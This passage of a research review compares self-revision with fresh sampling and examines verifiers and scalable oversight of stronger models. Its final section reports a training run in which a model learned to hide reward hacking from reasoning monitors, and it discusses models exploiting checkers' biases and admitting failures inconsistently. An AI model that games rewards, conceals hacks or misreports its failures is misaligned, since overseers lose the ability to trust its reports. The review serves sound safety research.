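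The 20% mixture seems to help with more than code. On four sets of logic problems, Qwen3-4B scored 46.7% before training, 48.8% after training only on solving problems, and 52.8% after training on the mixture. The mixture also raised the larger Qwen3-8B's average coding score from 49.8 to 51.5.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that alternating between solving and judging during training worked better than solving alone, by 2.5 points for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B and 1.4 for the 7B. Together, the two studies are better evidence for adding some judging to ordinary training than for replacing ordinary training with judging.

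Neither study found that training a model to judge solutions made it much better at choosing among its own answers. Ruan and colleagues had their model write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and judge each one 64 times, but picking the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve the score. Adding the verdicts of Chen's 1.5B model to a majority vote raised accuracy by 0 to 3.4 points on four benchmarks, and the largest gain amounts to one problem out of 30.

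### From a verdict to a correction

A right/wrong verdict shows only when a solution needs refining, not where or how to refine it. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a method called SCRIT to train Qwen2.5-72B to determine all three, without a stronger model as teacher. Qwen2.5-72B is much larger than the models in the other experiments.

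When the model critiqued solutions directly, it tended to approve wrong ones, so the researchers first showed it a correct solution to the same problem. The model described the key ideas, checked the other solution step by step until it found an error, gave a verdict and wrote a correction. It then checked the correction, and the researchers kept only critiques whose corrections the model judged fully correct. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of these critiques, leaving the correct solutions out of the input so that it had to learn to critique solutions without them.

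The table shows how often the model ended with the right answer after reading a solution and critiquing it, averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Solutions to critique | Before SCRIT | After SCRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions only | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| An even mixture of right and wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The model became much better at correcting wrong solutions from other sources, but barely better at correcting its own. About four-fifths of the small gain on its own solutions came from one multiple-choice benchmark, and on MATH its score fell slightly. SCRIT also made the model better at locating errors. Its average score, which combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions, rose from 37.8% to 45.0%.

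Training on inserted errors again worked worse than training on natural ones. In another version, the model added errors to correct solutions and learned from critiques of those. Its average score on the three tests fell from 53.0% to 49.0%, whereas SCRIT raised it to 58.3%. The inserted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

SCRIT relied on reference answers to sort the solutions into right and wrong, although Tang and colleagues describe it as working without external supervision. It also produced the least training data for the hardest problems. About 92% of the critiques for GSM8K passed the model's check, compared with 27% for olympiad problems. The experiments measured critique and correction but did not test whether the model also became better at solving problems from scratch.

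A model can even do worse when correcting another model's solutions than when solving the problems itself. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model correct a weaker model's AIME 2024 solutions, 23.3% of which were right. Before critique training, its corrections lowered accuracy to 20.0%, and after training they raised it to 33.3%. Yet the trained model solved 60.2% of the same 30 problems from scratch.

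## Revising an answer compared with sampling a new one

One reasoning model solved more AIME problems from scratch than by correcting a weaker model's solutions, so it performed better without them. Whether revision is worse than starting afresh in general depends on two opposing effects. An earlier attempt can supply partial progress, such as a correct set-up or a useful intermediate result, but it can also anchor the model, making it more likely to repeat the attempt's mistakes.

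Suppose that a model repeats its error in a share s of its revisions and succeeds in a share q of the others. Its fix rate is then

(1 − s)q.

If a new attempt would solve 20% of the same failed problems and s is one half, q must reach 40% for revision to do equally well, so partial progress has to double the model's chance of success to offset the anchoring.

In RISE and SCoRe, models trained to revise did somewhat better by revising than by writing the same number of independent solutions. Other studies have tested when this advantage holds.

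### Choosing the mix by difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed number of solutions between revisions and fresh attempts. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 to revise, using data similar to RISE's but easier to collect. For each training problem, they sampled 64 independent solutions and placed up to four wrong ones before a right one. They favoured wrong solutions whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its attempts instead of ignoring them.

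On 500 MATH problems, the model's accuracy rose gradually with each revision, including revisions beyond the four it had been trained on. But its context in training had contained only wrong answers, and it turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore picked the final answer from the whole series, using a majority vote or a verifier. With either method, a series of revisions was slightly more accurate than the same number of independent attempts.

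They then sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. With 128 solutions per problem, revision alone worked best on the easier problems. On harder ones, making several independent attempts and revising each worked best. This makes sense if the first attempt at an easy problem is usually on the right track, while a hard problem may need a different approach. On the hardest problems, extra computation of either kind helped very little.

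Choosing the best mix of revisions and fresh attempts for each difficulty level matched the accuracy of independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 solutions instead of 256. This comparison excludes the samples used to estimate difficulty, which far outnumbered the samples saved. The fresh attempts also came from the model trained to revise, and only about a fifth of its training examples lacked an earlier attempt. A model trained only to solve problems might have been a stronger baseline.

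### Forty revisions or ten fresh attempts

Reasoning models check their work without special training in revision, so one might expect them to gain more from revision. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 AIME problems. Their models included QwQ, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and three smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. When a model finished a solution, the researchers removed its final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let it continue. They did this 40 times.

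The accuracy of QwQ and the smallest DeepSeek model fell steadily. The two larger DeepSeek models improved at first and then fluctuated. For every model, fewer than 10% of revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. QwQ did so only 32% of the time, but most of its changes led to another wrong answer.

For comparison, the researchers sampled ten independent solutions and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is right. For the same number of generated tokens, independent solutions raised coverage much more than revisions did. Higher coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer, but independent solutions also improved accuracy under majority voting, which doesn't require this. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 59.8% with two solutions,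 where voting has no effect, and 72.9% with a majority vote over 16. Revisions stopped helping the same model after about 10,000 tokens.

Newer comparisons disagree. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent sampling with a majority vote beat sequential sampling on AIME 2025 for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 models at matched compute. However, its sequential method also used a different vote, which gives more weight to answers the model was more certain of, so some of its advantage may come from the voting rather than the revisions.

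### How a wrong draft anchors a model

The most direct evidence of anchoring comes from giving a model the same problems with and without a wrong solution. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, did this with 11 reasoning models on eight sets of tasks. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and used those models' wrong solutions as drafts. They prompted each model to verify the draft before writing its own solution.

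On competition mathematics, one wrong draft lowered most open models' accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 18.8% and Qwen3-32B from 54.8% to 31.3%. The strongest closed models were much less affected. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the same problems and hardly at all on some other problem sets.

To measure how closely the models followed the drafts, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so a program can count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. A successful correction would also resemble the draft, but accuracy fell as well.

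Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also examined the cases in which a model had correctly rejected the draft by itself. In those cases, the Nemotron models, which Nvidia trained for reasoning, recovered most or all of their accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual level. Rejecting a wrong draft is therefore not always enough to restore accuracy, because a model can still reuse the draft's faulty approach.

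Most of these drafts came from other models, but GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly refined its own solutions, while a majority vote over its independent solutions improved steadily. Drafts may do less harm on problems that a model would almost never solve anyway. When Qwen3-8B read two wrong drafts, its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 27.0% on one set of 16 contest problems but fell from 45.7% to 11.1% on AIME 2025.

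### One budget, four kinds of task

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared revision with fresh sampling on 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line jobs. They tested five low-cost reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5.

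The models answered mathematics and programming questions in up to four ways: writing one answer, writing two and letting a simple rule choose between them, writing three and choosing one themselves, or revising, which meant critiquing an answer and rewriting it only if they found a fault. The last two methods could each use up to four times the tokens allowed for a single answer. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next could run revision, because the other models' context windows were too small for a full-length critique.

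| Tasks | Model | One attempt | Choice of two | Choice of three | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Flash | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-Next | 51.7% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Programming | Flash | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Programming | Qwen3-Next | 76.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |

Across both models and both subjects, revision corrected only two of the 68 wrong first answers. One of those two first attempts had run out of tokens before producing an answer, so only the other was a real correction. Revision also lost two of the 252 right answers. The model changed one to a wrong answer, and the program submitted nothing for the other because the critique ran out of tokens.

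The methods had the same token limit, but their actual costs differed. With Flash on mathematics, revision cost $0.096 per problem and solved 48 problems, while sampling two answers cost $0.098 and solved 47. Choosing among three answers solved 52 but cost $0.176. A vote between two answers always keeps the first, so it could not improve on a single attempt. The mathematics results therefore don't show that fresh sampling is better for the same money, though revision left most errors in place even when the model had a large allowance for finding them.

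On programming problems, the benefit of sampling new answers depended heavily on how one was chosen. Each problem came with public examples of correct input and output. Picking whichever of two programs passed more of these examples raised the five models' average accuracy by 6.2 points, without losing any problem that a single attempt had solved. When the models wrote three programs and chose for themselves, average accuracy fell by 8.6 points, mostly because the models often failed to return a valid choice. Yang and colleagues later used the public examples to choose from the same sets of three programs and got 453 right answers out of 500, compared with 376 from the models' own choices and 419 from single attempts. At least one program was right in 457 of the sets, so this method found a right program in all but four of them.

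In workflows and command-line jobs, an action changes the environment, so a model cannot simply discard a failed attempt. The parallel methods therefore compared plans before carrying one out, and the revision method had the model review its progress after every two steps. Comparing plans lowered the five models' average accuracy on workflows by more than 4 points. Much of this loss is weak evidence about planning, because GPT-OSS and MiniMax usually failed to produce a plan or a choice in the required format.

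When Flash reviewed its progress, it completed 55 workflows instead of 78, and no command-line jobs instead of three. Qwen3-Next completed none in either case. With reviews, Flash completed 11 workflows that it had failed without them, but failed 34 that it had completed. These were separate runs, so the losses don't directly show that reviews ruined good work, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

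### Refining from several attempts at once

A model can also combine revision and fresh sampling by reading several independent attempts and then writing a new solution. In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with four attempts. A stronger model supplied 184,000 ordinary solutions and 184,000 refined ones, writing each refined solution after reading four attempts by the 7B model.

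Before training, refining from four attempts was no better than a vote over them, at 39.4% on average across five mathematics benchmarks. After training, refinement reached 73.6%, while a vote over the same four attempts reached 70.5%. Refinement generates a fifth solution, so the researchers also tested a vote over five attempts, which reached 71.1%. This comparison is fair and, if anything, favours voting, because refined solutions were shorter than fresh ones on all five benchmarks.

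Much of the gain came from recognising right answers that a vote would reject. On AIME 2024, when only one of the four attempts was right, refinement produced a right answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. When all four were wrong, refinement succeeded 5.9% of the time. At least one of two attempts was right on 62.5% of the problems, so all four were wrong on at most 37.5%. Building a right answer from four wrong ones can therefore account for at most about 2 of the 6 points by which refinement beat voting on this benchmark. A fresh attempt might also have solved some of those problems.

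In a smaller experiment, the same team compared learning to solve with learning to refine. They trained the model on 20,000 examples of solving, 20,000 of refining, or 10,000 of each, all drawn from the same questions.

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, refined from four | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, refined from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 38.3% | 44.3% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
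| Refining only | 26.4% | 45.0% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Half of each | 37.5% | 51.5% | 29.0% | 36.5% |

The model trained only to refine made much weaker first attempts than the model trained only to solve, but its refined answers were about as accurate. It had learned to use its attempts better, but only enough to make up for their lower quality. Training on a mixture of the two worked best, with almost no loss on first attempts. The experiment is good evidence that refining is partly a separate skill and worth training, but it doesn't suggest that refining is easier to learn than solving.

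### Feedback from running the program

Running a program can give a model outside information that it lacks when it reviews its own reasoning, but how much this helps depends on what the test reveals. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write programs to solve 100 kinds of combinatorial problem, such as scheduling and packing. An automatic check ran each program and reported crashes, wrongly formatted output and timeouts, but did not test whether the answers were correct. The model then had up to four rounds to fix the program.

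The researchers compared the first version of each program that ran successfully on a small example with the final version, using about 4,500 problem instances. In the four settings they report, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.5 points. The gains came almost entirely from instances on which the earlier program had crashed or broken the required format. Refinement did not make the programs noticeably faster. When a model had added an unsound shortcut to save time, it tended to keep the shortcut in later rounds. Error messages helped the models repair the faults described in them, but a program that ran without errors and gave a wrong answer produced no message to act on.

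*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested whether more informative feedback also helps small coding models correct wrong answers. After a failure, the model received either the original task alone, as a control for the benefit of simply trying again, its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, or the program with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In a fourth condition, it also had to diagnose the failure before rewriting. The table shows the share of 378 short Python tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder models solved within eight retries.

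| Model size | Task alone | Failed program and notice | With test output | With diagnosis as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. Retrying with test output added 12.2 points, while retrying without any feedback added 18.3 points and used about half as many tokens. The apparent gain from repair was therefore no more than the benefit of another try, and showing the model its failed program reduced that benefit. At every model size, test output made no measurable difference compared with a bare notice of failure.

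The programs show that the models anchored on their failed attempts. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task. Most of these near-copies evidently failed, although a successful repair can also change very little.

Revision demonstrates skill at correcting only if it beats a new attempt that uses the same amount of compute. Most of the models that met this standard had been trained to revise. Snell's revision model met it narrowly, and the 7B model that learned to refine from four attempts met it by 2.5 points. Small models without such training usually did better by starting again, even when their answer was known to be wrong.

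The disadvantage of revising may disappear as models improve. Verma tested six Qwen and DeepSeek coding models and found that seeing a failed program lowered performance by 13.8 points for the weakest model but only 1.9 for the strongest. Qwen models of every size copied their own work to about the same extent, so the disadvantage probably shrinks because stronger models' failed programs are better starting points. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and even if the disadvantage disappeared, revising would only match sampling a new answer. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the least affected by wrong drafts, so results from small models probably exaggerate how much revision harms the strongest ones.

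## What the difference implies for supervising stronger models

The comparisons between revising and starting again depended on knowing which solutions were right. People who supervise stronger models often won't know this, because the models' work will be too hard or too plentiful to judge unaided. Researchers use the term "scalable supervision" for methods of training and checking that still work under these conditions. Much of the research on these methods relies on the hope that judging and correcting solutions takes less skill than producing them. If so, people or weaker models could supervise work that they couldn't produce themselves.

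### Critics that help people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested part of this hope by training a model to write critiques for human evaluators. They reasoned that a person who can't find an error may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out, as with a bug in a program. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique identified the setting as a video game instead. Checking that correction against the story is much quicker than looking for every possible error in the summary.

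The researchers asked people to list the flaws in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques beside it. Some summaries were written by the model, some by people writing honestly, and some by people who deliberately hid a flaw. With the model's critiques, people found about 50% more flaws, and they found the hidden flaw 45% of the time instead of 27%. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques people wrote with assistance to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so the gain did not come from people accepting bad objections.

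The model's critiques helped evaluators even though they were less useful than critiques written by people, so a critic doesn't have to be better than the evaluators to help them. But even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The experiment doesn't show that a critic would help people judge work beyond their own skill, because the task was within their ability and took them at most ten minutes.

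Saunders and colleagues also doubt that every task has a form of assistance that is easier to check than the task itself. For example, a question about how to solve climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which depend on predictions about the climate.

### The generation-verification gap

The same study compared how well a model generates answers, discriminates between them and critiques them. The researchers put all three skills on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers each produced. For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and picked the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each, and people picked the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

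Picking an answer by discrimination or by critique beat taking a single answer, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. Researchers now usually use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model judges solutions than it writes them. On summaries, discrimination helped more than critique, and this difference showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. Saunders and colleagues take this as evidence that models can detect flaws they don't put into words. This matters for supervision because a person can check a critique but has to trust a verdict that comes without one.

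A less interesting explanation for the results on summaries is that the model may have recognised particular people's writing styles and learned whose work usually drew criticism. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination did better on logic puzzles, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on text that only stated invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They then tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could judge if a proposed cure was right. Verification consistently developed first, and at some points it was well above chance while generation was close to zero. The models also retained verification better than generation when they later learned unrelated facts.

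This is clear evidence that judging can take less training than producing, at least for recall. But recognising a fact is very different from following an argument, and Davidson and colleagues treat the gap in reasoning as a separate phenomenon. They also found that after they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. A verifier that accepts both can't tell a correction from the mistake it replaces.

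### Revising by written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced critique and revision into the training of AI assistants. The Anthropic researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For example, when a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app.

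The model then criticised its answer using one of 16 written principles and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this four times per prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning, with a model judging which of two answers better followed a principle.

A separate model trained on human preferences rated the answers less harmful with each revision, but also less helpful. Human raters found the model fine-tuned on the revisions less harmful than the purely helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. After the reinforcement learning stage, it was less harmful than both.

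This is a case of correction learned from weak supervision, since the only human guidance on harm was a short list of principles and some examples. But the original model's first answers were harmful because it had learned only to be helpful, not because it couldn't write harmless ones. Revision gave the model an instruction it had been missing, much as it did in the writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

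Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well when they revised without writing one. A reader can also usually tell from the text whether an answer explains how to break into a network, whereas a wrong step in a long proof can look exactly like a right one.

### Where the training signal came from

Most of the experiments on correcting reasoning had much stronger supervision than a list of principles.

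| Method | What supplied the training signal |
|---|---|
| GLoRe, S2R, SCRIT, Learning to Self-Verify | Reference answers |
| SCoRe | Reference answers for mathematics, test cases for code |
| Critique-Coder | Test cases |
| RISE, in its more successful version | Reference answers and a stronger model's solutions |
| Critique Fine-Tuning | A stronger model's critiques |
| Ye and colleagues' word problems | A program that inserted each error and its correction |

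Kamoi and colleagues found a similar pattern in studies up to May 2024. Models corrected themselves well when they had reliable outside feedback, but no study had convincingly shown that prompted models could do so on general tasks using their own feedback. *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, which learned from preferences between responses, is a partial exception among the later studies.

Success with these signals doesn't show that developers could teach correction without them. Suppose a supervisor accepts a share u of right solutions and a share v of wrong ones, and each accepted solution earns 1 point. Turning a wrong solution into a right one then raises the expected reward by

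u − v.

A perfect answer key accepts every right solution and no wrong ones, so the difference between the two acceptance rates is 1. If a supervisor accepts 90% of right solutions but also 80% of plausible wrong ones, the difference is only 0.1. If the supervisor accepts some kind of mistake more often than right solutions, the difference is negative, and training reinforces the mistake. Saunders and colleagues worried that models would learn to write flawed answers that exploit the biases of the people checking them.

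Developers could instead teach correction on problems with known answers and rely on the skill to carry over to problems without them. SCoRe's gains on code carried over from one set of Python tasks to another. With RISE, though, skill at revising carried over only to easier problems. The model tested was too weak to solve many harder problems by any method, so this result is limited evidence about current models. Still, supervising stronger models would require the skill to carry over from easier problems to harder ones.

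### Better solvers need reviewers with fewer false alarms

A reviewer who is good enough for today's models may do harm when the models improve. With first-attempt accuracy a and fix rate f, refinement raises accuracy only if the break rate b satisfies

b < f(1 − a)/a.

The limits below assume a fix rate of 30%.

| First-attempt accuracy | Break rate must stay below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
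| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

SCoRe's trained model, which spoiled 2.3% of its right answers on MATH, would meet the limit at 80% accuracy but not at 95%.

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones, and revision repairs half of the flagged wrong solutions but spoils half of the flagged right ones. If the solver is right 80% of the time, then out of 1,000 solutions the reviewer flags 120 wrong ones and 80 right ones. Revision repairs 60 and spoils 40, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%.

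If the solver is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer flags 30 wrong solutions and 95 right ones out of 1,000. Revision repairs 15 of the wrong solutions and spoils about 48 of the right ones, so accuracy falls to just under 92%. About three-quarters of the flags are now false alarms, even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed. To break even, the reviewer would have to flag only about 3% of right solutions instead of 10%. Harder problems may also produce subtler errors, which would lower the fix rate and require even fewer false alarms to break even.

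If a supervisor confirms each reported error before anyone revises the answer, a false alarm will usually waste time rather than ruin a right answer. This works only if the reviewer gives reasons the supervisor can check, which is another advantage of a critique over a verdict alone.

### Judging proofs without an answer key

Proofs are a good test of this idea because a proof has no final number that a program can check against a reference answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge proofs, then used its judgements to train a model that writes them. Mathematical experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The judging model learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.

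A verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's critiques as well, and trained a second verifier, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real. Adding its judgements to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured this gain, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

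The model that writes proofs also had to learn to judge its own work. When Shao and colleagues first asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded it with

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns nothing. If the model gives the proof 0 and explains the faults well, it earns 0.24, while a rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. Admitting failure therefore pays, but solving the problem pays more.

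The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human contestant scored 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. Letting the model revise a proof up to seven times improved its average score on another set of olympiad problems, but the researchers measured that improvement with their own verifier.

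DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a learned verifier can train a strong prover without reference solutions. It doesn't show that the verifier can be weaker than the prover, because each round of training started the prover from the verifier's weights. The labels also came from experts who could judge the proofs.

Computer-checked proof puts the supervisor in a much stronger position. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is written as code, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules, however capable the prover is. Kamoi and colleagues list an early example, the 2023 prover Baldur, which used a proof assistant for feedback. The supervisor still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Most work people want from AI, such as a policy report, has no formal statement to check.

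### How weak the supervisor can be

The case for optimism is that a supervisor can replace skill with effort. For its hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, and it stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If one critique has only a 5% chance of catching a flaw, and the critiques are independent, at least one of 64 will catch it with probability

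1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each critique has a 1% chance of objecting to a perfect proof, about 47% of perfect proofs will draw at least one objection from 64 critiques. That is why Shao and colleagues needed the meta-verifier. They report that checking an objection is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. In the last two rounds of training, repeated critiques and checks replaced human labels entirely, and the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

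*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that critiques of critiques can help people too, whether they are reviewing other people's work or a model's. It suggests that each further level shifts attention from details to general principles, and that people are better at comparing arguments than at grading them from scratch. Models benefited less when they did the critiquing themselves, and the paper recommends training them to identify critical errors instead of merely adding up the earlier verdicts.

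A sceptic would reply that repeated checks aren't independent. If a verifier can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, 64 critiques are no better than one. In the automatic labelling for DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof received the top score if no critique found a genuine fault. A proof whose flaws every critique missed would therefore enter the next round of training as an example of a correct proof. Because such proofs earn full reward, training would also push the prover towards producing them.

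The disagreement comes down to whether the supervisor misses the same mistakes that the model makes. A model that checks its own work often does. Wu and colleagues found that models caught inserted errors far more reliably than natural ones. A weaker supervisor of a different kind might miss different mistakes, which would make it more useful than its skill alone suggests. It is encouraging that people can grade competition proofs they couldn't have written, but those problems have known solutions, and the graders could take longer than the contestants.

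### What training does to disclosure

Supervisors also rely on what a model reveals about its own work. Developers commonly have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned, based on those tests, that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

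Training on critiques of a model's reasoning could make this worse, because the model can satisfy the critic by changing what it writes instead of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

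Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that during the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who tracked the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

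This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The result counts only against training a model to avoid critiques, not against using critiques to inform people.

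How often a model admits failure can change even when training never scores it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small Qwen model that had been fine-tuned to admit when it failed and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 repeats of this training, the model solved 34.0% to 49.0% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from 25.7% to 90.3% of its failures.

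Training did not consistently suppress admissions. They rose in ten of the runs and fell in ten, and the average went from 67.7% to 62.8%. A supervisor can tell almost nothing about this difference between runs from accuracy. In one test, Feng and colleagues restored a single run from its halfway point and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest range among eight such tests.

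The instability extends beyond admitting mistakes. When the fine-tuning data contained the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Behaviour seems able to drift when training specifies it only loosely.

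Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts, although this lowered accuracy in the small models. DeepSeekMath-V2 takes a more direct approach and rewards the model for assessing its own proofs accurately. That may keep admissions more stable, but Shao and colleagues report on only one final model, so their results don't show how much its honesty would vary if they trained it again.
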